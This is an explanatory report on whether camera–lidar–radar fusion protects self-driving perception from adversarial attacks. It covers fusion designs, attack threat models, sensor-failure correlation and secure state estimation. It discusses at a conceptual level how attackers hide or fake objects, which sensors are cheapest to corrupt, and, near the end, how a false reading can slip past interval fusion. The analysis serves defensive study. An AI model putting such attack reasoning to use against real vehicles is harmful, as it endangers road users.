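# Does multi-sensor fusion make autonomous perception robust to adversarial attack?

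## How does a self-driving car combine camera, lidar and radar, and what counts as an attack?

Multi-sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings. Self-driving vehicles use it for perception, the stage of the software that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects before a planning stage chooses a path. Most carry cameras along with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures it with radio waves. Neural networks do most of the detection, and a deliberately altered input can make them miss a real object or detect one that does not exist. An attack that deceives the camera may not deceive the lidar, so researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against attacks on a single sensor. Whether it works depends on how the system combines its data and what the attacker can change.

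### What each sensor measures

Attack papers often use two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI contains recordings made in Karlsruhe in 2011 from a station wagon with four cameras and one lidar. Its detection benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images. nuScenes contains 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded by two cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar each. KITTI has no radar data, so testing radar requires another dataset.

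A camera records colour, edges and texture in fine detail, but a detector working from a single image has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size. Lidar measures distance directly and produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each carry a reflectance value. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) puts the average KITTI scan at about 120,000 points. That is still sparser than an image, and it contains far less information about what kind of object the laser has hit. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives radar a range of 200 to 300 m, against 50 to 150 m for typical lidar. Radar also measures velocity directly from the Doppler shift of the echo, but its returns are sparser than lidar's and less precise in position. In the nuScenes recordings, an object 80 m away can still have 100 lidar points on it, while radar gives at most 40 returns at 10 m and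 10 at 50 m.

Radar software also filters the data before any neural network receives it. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The radar transmits a wave of steadily rising frequency, and software converts the echo into a signal over distance, in which each object appears as a peak. The software then discards every peak below a threshold, which it sets from the background noise, so a car with a weak enough echo is missing from the data the network receives.

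Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, with MonoDIS, a camera-only one, and found that their overall accuracy was almost identical. The lidar detector was much better on cars, with an average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100%) of 68.4% against 47.8% for the camera detector. On bicycles it scored only 1.1%, against 24.5% for the camera detector, because thin objects return few laser points. The camera detector located objects less accurately, with an average error of 74 cm against 52 cm for the lidar detector, and its velocity error was nearly five times as large.

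### From raw data to a 3D box

Take a car parked 20 m ahead. In the camera image it is a patch of pixels, and in the point cloud a scatter of points on the surfaces that face the scanner. Radar adds a handful of returns whose velocity, once the software has subtracted the vehicle's own motion, is zero. (So is that of the kerb and the lamp post, which is why radar's best measurement helps less with parked cars than with moving ones.)

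To combine these data, the system must know which pixel and which laser point belong to the same spot in the world. That is the job of calibration. In KITTI, a lidar point **x** lands in the image at the position

$$\mathbf{y} = P_{\text{rect}}\; R_{\text{rect}}\; T_{\text{velo}}^{\text{cam}}\; \mathbf{x}$$

Here $T_{\text{velo}}^{\text{cam}}$ is the rotation and shift from the scanner's coordinates to the camera's, $R_{\text{rect}}$ is the rotation that aligns the cameras' image planes, and $P_{\text{rect}}$ projects the 3D point onto the image. The projection multiplies the point's offset from the camera's axis by the focal length and divides the result by depth. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right falls 70 pixels right of the image centre. A calibration error of half a degree would move it by about 6 pixels, or about 17 cm at that distance.

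The timing of the sensors also matters. Geiger and his co-authors fitted the rotating scanner with a contact that triggered the cameras whenever the scanner faced forward. They also recalibrated all the sensors after every day of recording.

One way to align camera and lidar data is to project the lidar points into the image, but this discards most of the camera's features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes for small regions of its input. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) calculate in *BEVFusion* that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of camera features match a lidar point. Their system instead places features from both sensors in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the scene.

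Lidar features are easy to place in the grid because the network only has to flatten them along the vertical axis. Camera features are harder to place because their depth is unknown. For every cell of the image's feature map, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, weighted by the probability, and pools the copies that fall in the same grid square. With six cameras, this makes about two million points per frame. If the predicted depths for the parked car peak at 20 m, its image features land in the same squares as its laser points, but if they peak at 26 m, the features land on the road behind it.

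The network joins the two sets of features square by square, and a few more layers compensate for such small misalignments. One output branch marks the likely centres of objects, and others estimate size, heading and velocity. The result for the parked car is a 3D box with a class label and a confidence score. A last step deletes all boxes whose confidence falls below a set threshold. Much of what follows concerns attempts to push confidence scores above or below that threshold.

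### Early, deep, late and cascaded fusion

BEVFusion uses **deep fusion**, in which each sensor has its own encoder (the part of the network that turns raw data into features) and the system joins the learned features inside the network. A fusion system may also join the data earlier or later, or let one sensor direct the processing of another.

**Early fusion** combines raw or lightly processed sensor data before the main network. PointPainting, for example, labels each lidar point with the semantic class of the image pixel it projects onto, such as "car" or "road", and passes the labeled points to an ordinary lidar detector. It is not purely early fusion, because a separate network has already processed the image. Early fusion is sensitive to misalignment of the sensor data in space or time, according to *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*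 (2019).

In **late fusion** each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system merges the finished detections. The survey *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists CLOCs, a camera–lidar system, as its example. A common method projects the lidar box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap by more than a fixed fraction. Industry used late fusion for decades, according to *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), because engineers can build and debug each sensor's pipeline separately.

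**Cascaded fusion** uses one sensor's detections to choose which part of another sensor's data to search. Frustum PointNet first finds objects in the camera image, then extends each 2D box into a frustum, a truncated pyramid that widens away from the camera. It searches only the lidar points inside that frustum. If the image detector misses the parked car, there is no frustum for it, and the lidar points on the car go unexamined.

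Papers use these names differently. When separate encoders produce features and the network then joins them, Huang and colleagues call the design deep fusion, while *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* classifies all fusion in feature space as early. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, classify one system of this design as late fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, define early fusion as joining data before feature extraction but then give a formula that joins extracted features. Huang and colleagues also object that the usual scheme assumes both sensors go through matching stages, when some systems join finished lidar proposals to nearly raw image data. A claim such as "early fusion is more robust" therefore means little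 until one has checked how the system in question combines its data. Experiments that compare the stages under attack come later in the report.

### What counts as an attack

The textbook definition of an adversarial perturbation is an optimisation problem. Write $x_C$, $x_L$ and $x_R$ for the camera, lidar and radar data, $f$ for the fusion network, $y$ for the objects really present, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from $y$. An attacker who can alter the camera image looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

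$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_C + \delta,\; x_L,\; x_R),\; y\big)$$

Without the bound $\varepsilon$, the attacker could replace the whole picture, and we would learn nothing from the network's failure. With one common choice of norm, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For a point cloud, the bound might limit how far points move or how many the attacker can add.

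The problem above describes a **single-source attack**, which alters one modality (one kind of sensor data) and leaves the others clean. A **joint attack** alters two or more at once, so the maximum runs over $\delta_C$ and $\delta_L$ together. Setting either to zero gives back the single-source problem, so with the same budget for each sensor, the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best single-source attack. Only experiments can show how much stronger it is. For a large network, attackers search for a good solution instead of computing the exact maximum, so a failed search does not prove that no successful perturbation exists.

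The attacker's goal determines what the attack optimises. A hiding attack lowers the confidence score of the bounding box around a real object until the system deletes the box, which risks a collision. A creating attack (Khan and colleagues also call it an appearing attack) raises the confidence score of a box in empty space, which can make the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily. Some studies instead aim to degrade detection in general.

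Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. In a **black-box** attack, the model's internals are hidden, so the attacker has to query it repeatedly or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Zhu and colleagues defend assuming white-box access to a commercial vehicle on the grounds that some companies publish their driving software, and that an attacker could buy the same model of car and reverse-engineer it. The assumption is plausible for the open platforms, but harder to judge for the rest.

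A **digital** attack edits the recorded data just before they enter the network. A **physical** attack puts an object or pattern in the scene, or interferes with the sensor using light, sound or radio signals. Physical attacks have to work despite changes in distance, angle and weather, and the attacker cannot set every pixel independently, so a digital result can overstate what is feasible on a road. Khan and colleagues found that most of their 48 studies ran in simulation or on datasets, and that only some included physical tests.

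Two of the papers already mentioned use the word "attack" for very different threat models, so their results measure different things. Zhu and colleagues study a white-box, physical, joint attack that aims to hide one chosen vehicle from camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Zhou and colleagues study black-box, digital, single-source attacks with no particular target. Most of their camera attacks are forms of blur at a chosen strength, and none uses the model's gradients. The damage from these fixed methods is a lower bound on what an attacker could do by optimising against the model with the same freedom to alter the image.

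The same formula yields the best-known defence. **Adversarial training** puts perturbed examples into the training data, so that the network learns parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under attack:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\; y\big) \Big]$$

Adversarial training generates an attack on the current network, updates the network to resist it, and repeats, often with clean examples mixed in. This takes a lot of computation, and as Zhou and colleagues note, the trained model can still fail against a kind of attack that wasn't used in training.

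### How researchers measure the damage

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but also produces more false boxes (lower precision). Average precision summarises that trade-off as the area under the precision–recall curve, and **mean average precision (mAP)** averages it over object classes. The score also depends on what counts as a correct box. For the original 2D part of KITTI, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun required a detected box to overlap the true box by more than 50% (*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*). Caesar and colleagues dropped overlap for nuScenes, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift leaves no overlap. They count a match when the centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground, and average over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) as well as over classes. mAP scores from the two datasets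 are therefore not comparable.

The **nuScenes detection score (NDS)** adds the quality of the boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors $e_i$ cover position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting. They can separate detectors with nearly the same mAP, such as PointPillars (30.5%) and MonoDIS (30.4%). MonoDIS has a velocity error of 1.55 m/s, which the formula caps at 1, so velocity adds nothing to its overall score, which is 38.4% compared with 45.3% for PointPillars.

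Both scores can understate a dangerous attack. An annotated nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles on average, and an attack that deletes only the one directly ahead hardly changes the mean. The five error terms would not reflect the loss either, because they cover only objects the detector has found.

**Attack success rate** avoids this by counting the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, but that goal differs between studies. Making a car vanish from one frame is much easier than keeping it hidden while the victim vehicle drives towards it, as Zhu and colleagues set out to do. If an attack worked in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, it would hide the car for ten frames in a row only 35% of the time. Frames are not independent in practice, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

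## Why are several sensors expected to defeat an attack on one?

Khan and colleagues mark 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed as proposing fusion as a defence, but complain that such proposals often include no experiment showing that fusion would stop the attack in question.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, mainly to challenge it. As long as an attacker does not attack every sensor at once, a fusion algorithm could in principle use the unattacked sensors to detect or prevent the attack. They add that researchers in the field generally believe this, and so treat fusion as a general defence.

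Taken literally, this means only that a suitable algorithm exists. Concluding that an actual car is safe also requires assuming that its sensors fail independently, that its fusion rule follows the uncorrupted sensor when they disagree, and that corrupting two sensors is harder for an attacker than corrupting one. The word "redundancy" tends to cover all three assumptions, but the evidence for each is quite different.

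### When the sensors disagree

Suppose the camera detects nothing ahead and the lidar detects a car. An attacker could have hidden a real car from the camera or added fake points to the lidar data, and the software can't tell which from these two reports alone. If it accepts any object that either sensor reports, it detects the hidden car but also brakes for a fake one. A rule that requires both sensors to agree prevents the false braking, but the vehicle then drives into the hidden car. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) describes the same trade-off for a committee of neural networks: if any one member can report a pedestrian, a bigger committee will probably raise more false alarms. A third sensor can break a tie, within limits that the next section explains.

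A deep fusion network such as BEVFusion has no explicit rule of this kind. It learns how to weigh its sensors from training data, and if those data are clean, it isn't trained to detect which sensor is unreliable. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) says that, for ordinary faults, fusion can mask a degraded sensor but does not thereby identify which sensor is faulty.

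### What independence is worth

Suppose each of two sensors misses a given obstacle with probability $p = 0.01$, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, the probability that both miss is $p^2 = 0.0001$, a hundred times lower than with one sensor.

Reliability engineers often correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's failures comes from a common cause that disables both at once:

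$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a common cause, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the probability if failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. A third sensor exposed to the same cause would only lower it to 0.0010.

Gottschalk and his co-authors reach a similar formula from the correlation $\rho$ between the two sensors' failures:

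$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ this also gives 0.0011. The better the individual sensors, the more a small correlation matters. If each sensor fails with probability 0.0001, a correlation of only 0.01 makes double failures about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently.

The argument so far concerns missed obstacles, not false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, and each independently raises a false alarm 1% of the time, adding the second sensor nearly doubles the false alarm rate, to 1.99%.

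A common cause can make two sensors fail together even when neither is defective. If one scene in ten is foggy, and each sensor independently misses 10% of obstacles in fog and none otherwise, then each sensor fails 1% of the time overall. Treating their failures as independent across all scenes would put the probability of a double miss at 0.01², or 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, which is ten times higher because fog affects both sensors at once. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a binomial model for redundant sensors, which assumes independent errors, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence.

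Parked cars may be a real case of two sensors failing together. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the algorithms for radar and lidar both sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that both miss the same one. Using sensors with different physical principles reduces such shared weaknesses but doesn't remove them entirely. Combining sensors can also introduce new faults. Possenti and colleagues list miscalibration and timing mismatches between sensors, either of which can spoil the fused result even when the camera and the lidar both work perfectly.

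Gottschalk and colleagues measured how correlated neural networks' errors are by training pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of animals and machines. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data reduced it most, from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while using different architectures made hardly any difference. If each network failed 1% of the time and the correlation was 0.58, adding the second network would remove only about 40% of the failures.

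They also tried "toy" sensors, which viewed the same 3D digit from different directions. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but the system still fell well short of what independence predicts. They say that none of this transfers directly to camera, lidar and radar, and I see no reason to disagree, because a camera and a lidar have much less in common than two classifiers given the same picture.

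So the correlation between real sensors is probably lower, but someone has to measure it. The same paper calculates that showing the correlation is low enough for the $p^2$ argument takes about as many test samples as testing the whole system directly.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Software engineers had the same dispute in the 1980s. In N-version programming, different people each write a program from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. The idea was already in use, for instance in the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which compared the outputs of two programs.

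Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in their 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, 9 at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

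Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The students had not copied each other's errors, as far as anyone could tell, and programs from the two universities shared some failures. Some students had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson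 suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

Knight and Leveson later responded to critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their result held for one small application. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it fails to work.

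I think the analogy with sensors is useful but loose, because the 27 programs all received identical inputs, while a camera and a lidar receive different ones. The mechanism still carries over, since a small, distant or half-hidden object is hard for both sensors, even if different teams built the two detectors working separately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

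### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, presents the most developed version of the redundancy argument for cars. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production vehicle would contain both subsystems, each building its own full model of the surroundings. Mobileye contrasts this with "complementary" sensors, which each detect only some elements of the scene and contribute to a single model.

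Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the arithmetic. He was an engineer at Intel and a vice president at Mobileye. His target is one safety-relevant sensing failure in 10 million hours of driving, which would take an impractical amount of driving to prove directly. But if the camera subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, and the radar–lidar subsystem does too, independence gives a double failure once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000 hours within months. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but he also puts human drivers at one injury accident per 50,000 hours, which makes the ratio 2,000.)

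Mobileye is mainly interested here in how much test data validation requires. It estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early. *AV safety demands true redundancy*, another Mobileye page, gives the latter figure as "millions" of hours, so the estimates are rough. They also come from a company describing its own product.

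The calculation doesn't need perfect independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper behind Mobileye's approach, requires only approximate independence in one direction, meaning that double failures must not be much more frequent than the product of the separate rates. With Weast's figures, they could be ten times as frequent as that product and still meet his target. By the correlation formula above, a correlation of just 0.0009 would use up that margin, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations even as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. At 0.01, the combined system would fail about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times better than either subsystem and 20 times better than Weast's human driver, but misses his target by a factor of ten.

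The design has merit even if the headline number is optimistic. If mud covers the front camera, a car that can drive on radar and lidar alone is in a much better position than one whose single model needs every sensor. But Weast has accidental failures in mind, such as mud on a lens or a metal plate that confuses the radar. He also treats false positives as a comfort issue, because unnecessary braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. An attacker who wants the car to brake hard on a motorway would only need to fool one subsystem.

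### An attacker chooses the correlation

All the probabilities so far are averages over situations that arise by chance, but an attacker can choose the situation. There were two inputs on which eight of Knight and Leveson's programs failed. A random tester would come across one of them about once in 500,000 runs, but someone who knew the inputs could supply one every time. The rarity of a joint failure in ordinary driving therefore matters little for security if an attacker can find and reproduce it.

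If an attack on the camera alone makes it certain to miss the obstacle, the probability that both sensors miss it rises from $p^2$ to $p$, or from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the first example. The attacker can also choose a scene where the lidar is already weak. For instance, if the attacker wants to hide a bicycle from the camera, a lidar detector as poor at detecting bicycles as PointPillars would add little protection.

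If an attack makes both sensors fail whenever it is present, their failures under attack are perfectly correlated, whatever the correlation was in testing. A low correlation in ordinary driving therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can do, but it is still weak evidence in favour of fusion, since it suggests that the two detectors rely on different features of an object and that an attacker has to change both.

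### The cheapest set of sensors to corrupt

Since the attacker chooses, it makes more sense to ask what an attack costs than how often one would occur by accident. Write $C(A)$ for the cost of corrupting a set of sensors $A$, including equipment, expertise and the risk of getting caught. Write $\mathcal{W}$ for the collection of all sets whose corruption is enough to reach the attacker's goal. The cost of the attack is then

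$$C^* = \min_{A \in \mathcal{W}} C(A)$$

The fusion rule matters because it determines which sets belong to $\mathcal{W}$. Suppose, in invented units, that it costs 1 to corrupt the camera, 4 for the radar and 6 for the lidar, and that the costs add up. The cheapest successful attack then costs:

| Fusion rule | Attacker's goal | Lidar only | Lidar + camera | Lidar + camera + radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
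| Accept an object if any sensor reports it | Hide a real object | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Accept an object if any sensor reports it | Create a fake one | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept an object only if all sensors report it | Hide a real object | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept an object only if all sensors report it | Create a fake one | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Adding a camera to the lidar-only car raises the effort needed for one attack from 6 to 7, but lowers it for the opposite attack from 6 to 1, because the attacker can now corrupt the camera instead of the lidar. Adding radar as well makes the harder attack even harder but doesn't change the easier one. With a two-out-of-three vote, both attacks would take an effort of 5, which is the effort needed to corrupt the camera and the radar.

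Cascaded fusion fits the same pattern. As we saw, hiding an object from the camera is enough to hide it from Frustum PointNet. The attack is therefore no harder than on a camera-only car, and if cameras are easier to fool than lidar, it is easier than on a lidar-only car.

The values in the table also depend on the attacker needing a separate effort for each sensor. If a single object can fool all of them with an effort of 3, every 7 and 11 in the table becomes a 3. A later section covers whether such objects exist. An attacker can also corrupt parts of the system other than the sensors. A fused system has to match timestamps and coordinates between sensors, which a car with one sensor does not, so the sets in $\mathcal{W}$ should include the shared clock and calibration. Khan and colleagues make the general point that the fusion logic is itself a new dependency that an attacker can target.

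The available evidence shows which real attacks are harder, but not by how much. Khan and colleagues find that camera attacks are easier to carry out, often without knowledge of the model's internals, while spoofing lidar or radar signals takes more specialised knowledge and resources. That supports the idea that an attacker who has to spoof each sensor's signal separately needs more skill and resources. But they place most of the published attacks on fusion in the more accessible group, because those attacks put physical objects in the scene and don't interfere with the sensors' signals.

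Cao and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding sensors as a short-term measure, such as radar or more cameras and lidars at different positions. They expect this to make an attack object harder to produce, but do not expect it to make one impossible.

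## What can be guaranteed when some sensors report false data?

A two-out-of-three vote can overrule one corrupted sensor if all three measure the same thing. Control engineers have worked out how far this idea extends in research on **secure state estimation**, which means recovering a system's true state when an unknown subset of its sensors reports false data. Its theorems limit how many sensors the attacker has corrupted, but not how false the data are. Within that limit they cover every possible attack, including untried ones, but they assume a lot about the system and its sensors.

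### A linear model with false readings

Suppose the car ahead is now moving. The state $x$ has two entries, the gap to that car and the speed at which the gap changes. The standard model comes from Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, which appeared as a journal paper in 2014:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t)$$

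The matrix $A$ gives the change from one time step to the next. In the example, the new gap is the old gap plus speed times the length of the step, and the speed stays the same. Each row of $C$ describes what one of the $p$ sensors measures, and $y$ collects their readings. The attack vector $e$ has a zero for every sound sensor and can have any number for a corrupted one. It is sparse, meaning at most $q$ of its entries are ever nonzero.

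Fawzi and his co-authors assume that the attacker corrupts an unknown but fixed set of sensors. They argue that the set can be treated as fixed because taking over a sensor takes much longer than running the estimation. The attacker can falsify any reading from these sensors at any time.

Without an attack, a system is **observable** if the readings over time determine the state. A sensor that measures only the gap makes the system observable here, because two readings in a row also give the speed. If the only sensor measures speed, the system isn't observable, because the readings are the same whether the car is 10 m or 50 m away.

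In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) call a system **$s$-sparse observable** if it remains observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. An estimator's guarantees depend on the largest $s$ for which this holds.

### Why correction takes twice the redundancy of detection

Detecting an attack on up to $q$ sensors requires the system to remain observable when any $q$ sensors are removed. Suppose removing some set of $q$ sensors makes the system unobservable. Then there is a nonzero difference in state, $z$, that has no effect on the remaining sensors' readings. An attacker who controls the $q$ sensors can add $CA^t z$ to their readings, and the full set of readings becomes $CA^t(x+z)$, where $x$ is the true initial state. Uncompromised sensors would give the same readings if the initial state were $x+z$, so no test can detect the attack.

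The condition is also sufficient. Suppose all the readings, including the falsified ones, fit some state $x'$. The untouched sensors then fit both $x$ and $x'$. These sensors determine the state on their own, so $x' = x$, and the attacker hasn't changed anything.

Correcting the attack, meaning recovering $x$ despite it, requires the system to remain observable after the removal of any $2q$ sensors. Suppose again that it doesn't, and that $z$ has no effect on any sensor outside some set of $2q$. Split that set into two halves, $a$ and $b$, with $q$ sensors each. Let $e_a(t)$ equal $CA^t z$ on the sensors in $a$ and zero elsewhere, and let $e_b(t)$ equal $-CA^t z$ on those in $b$ and zero elsewhere. Then

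$$CA^t x + e_a(t) \;=\; CA^t (x+z) + e_b(t)$$

The same readings can come from state $x$ with half $a$ corrupted or from state $x+z$ with half $b$ corrupted. Both explanations involve only $q$ corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can tell which is true, regardless of computing power.

For the other direction, suppose two states fit the readings, each with its own set of at most $q$ corrupted sensors. At least $p - 2q$ sensors lie outside both sets, and their readings fit both states. If those readings determine the state, the two states must be the same.

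Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha (2015), in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the same result for systems that evolve in continuous time. They expected to need more sensors than the attacker corrupts, since otherwise no sound reading is left, but found it "somewhat unexpected" that they needed more than twice the number corrupted. The doubling also appears outside linear systems. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (2017), which studies systems that move between discrete states, requires the system to remain observable after removing everything that any two possible attacks could affect, because the software isn't told which of them it faces.

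If every sensor can determine the state on its own, the limits are as follows.

| Sensors | Corrupted sensors the system can detect | Corrupted sensors it can correct for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Once the condition fails, the attacker can make the error as large as they like, because any multiple of $z$ also has no effect on the same sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) uses this to build a case in which the true state is outside its safe limits but the readings fit a safe state just as well.

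The table gives the best case, because many sensors can't determine the state alone. Suppose six sensors track the car ahead, three measuring the gap and three measuring only speed. The system is guaranteed to tolerate only one corrupted sensor, rather than the two it could tolerate if each sensor could determine the state alone. If two gap sensors report 50 m and the third correctly reports 30 m, the speed sensors can't show which reading is right.

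Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the maximum, which is the largest whole number below $p/2$. "Almost all" means all but a set of measure zero, as if the entries of $A$ and $C$ were drawn at random. Engineers don't build systems that way, and the paper's simulation of a power network shows why this matters. The network has 35 sensors and ten state variables, yet it becomes unobservable without the one sensor that measures a generator's rotor angle. The simulations therefore exempted that sensor from attack. The algorithm always recovered the state with up to four of the other sensors corrupted, and did so in more than 90% of runs with up to 12 corrupted. However, the corrupted sensors were chosen at random, whereas a competent attacker would target the rotor-angle sensor.

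### Computing the answer, with and without noise

Even when an answer exists, finding it can be slow. The most direct method looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Determining how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate is also hard, and can require checking up to $2^p$ subsets of its $p$ sensors.

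A common shortcut minimises the total size of the mismatches instead of the number of sensors that mismatch. This turns the search into a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. In the simplest case, where several sensors measure one fixed quantity, this means taking the median. If three sensors report 29, 29 and 52 m, the median is 29 m and the average is 36.7 m. Replacing 52 with 5,200 would raise the average to about 1,753 m but leave the median at 29 m.

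In larger systems, the shortcut can fail where an exhaustive search would succeed. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on a random system with 20 sensors, in which any method can tolerate at most nine corrupted sensors. The shortcut recovered every initial state within 15 time steps as long as fewer than six sensors were corrupted.

The computational hardness matters less than it might seem for a car, because a car has few sensors. The nuScenes cars carry 12, which makes 4,096 subsets, or eight if one counts only the three sensor types (camera, lidar and radar). An exhaustive method, such as the one Chong and colleagues propose, is then feasible. With three sensors and at most one corrupted, it computes an estimate from each pair, compares it with the estimates from each member alone, and keeps the pair with the smallest discrepancy. At least one member of every pair is sound, so a pair whose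 estimates agree perfectly must be right.

Noise makes real sensors disagree slightly all the time, so the software has to allow some discrepancy, and a false reading within that allowance goes unnoticed. Chong and colleagues show that a second version of their method, which updates its estimate continuously, keeps the estimation error bounded when the noise is bounded. The bound may still be too loose to be useful. If a sensor measures the gap to within 10 cm, the speed computed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 2 m/s. The speed is observable from those readings in theory, but an error that large would make the estimate of little use for driver assistance.

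### Fusing intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each reading as an interval wide enough to allow for noise, so a working sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least $n-f$ of the intervals. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest points that at least $n-f$ intervals cover and returns the interval between them, which must contain the true value. This takes little more computation than sorting the endpoints.

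Suppose a car is 29 m ahead. The lidar reports [28, 30] m, the radar reports [27, 31] m, and an attacker has made the camera report [45, 60] m. Assuming at most one of the three sensors is wrong, the algorithm keeps the points that lie in at least two intervals, which gives [28, 30] m. The camera's interval doesn't overlap this result, so the camera must be wrong and the software can discard its reading.

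Without the radar, the same rule has to keep every point that even one interval covers. The result runs from 28 to 60 m, including the stretch between 30 and 45 m that neither sensor reported. It does contain the true distance, but is far too wide for deciding whether to brake. As with any two sensors, the software can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. (A later section covers alarms built on such disagreements.)

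Even with three sensors, a more careful attacker can avoid detection. Suppose the camera reports [30.5, 45.5], an interval just as wide as before and still false. It now overlaps the radar's interval from 30.5 to 31, so the fused result stretches to [28, 31]. The test doesn't flag the camera because its interval overlaps that result. The attacker has added one metre of uncertainty, much less than the 15 m or more that the cruder attack attempted.

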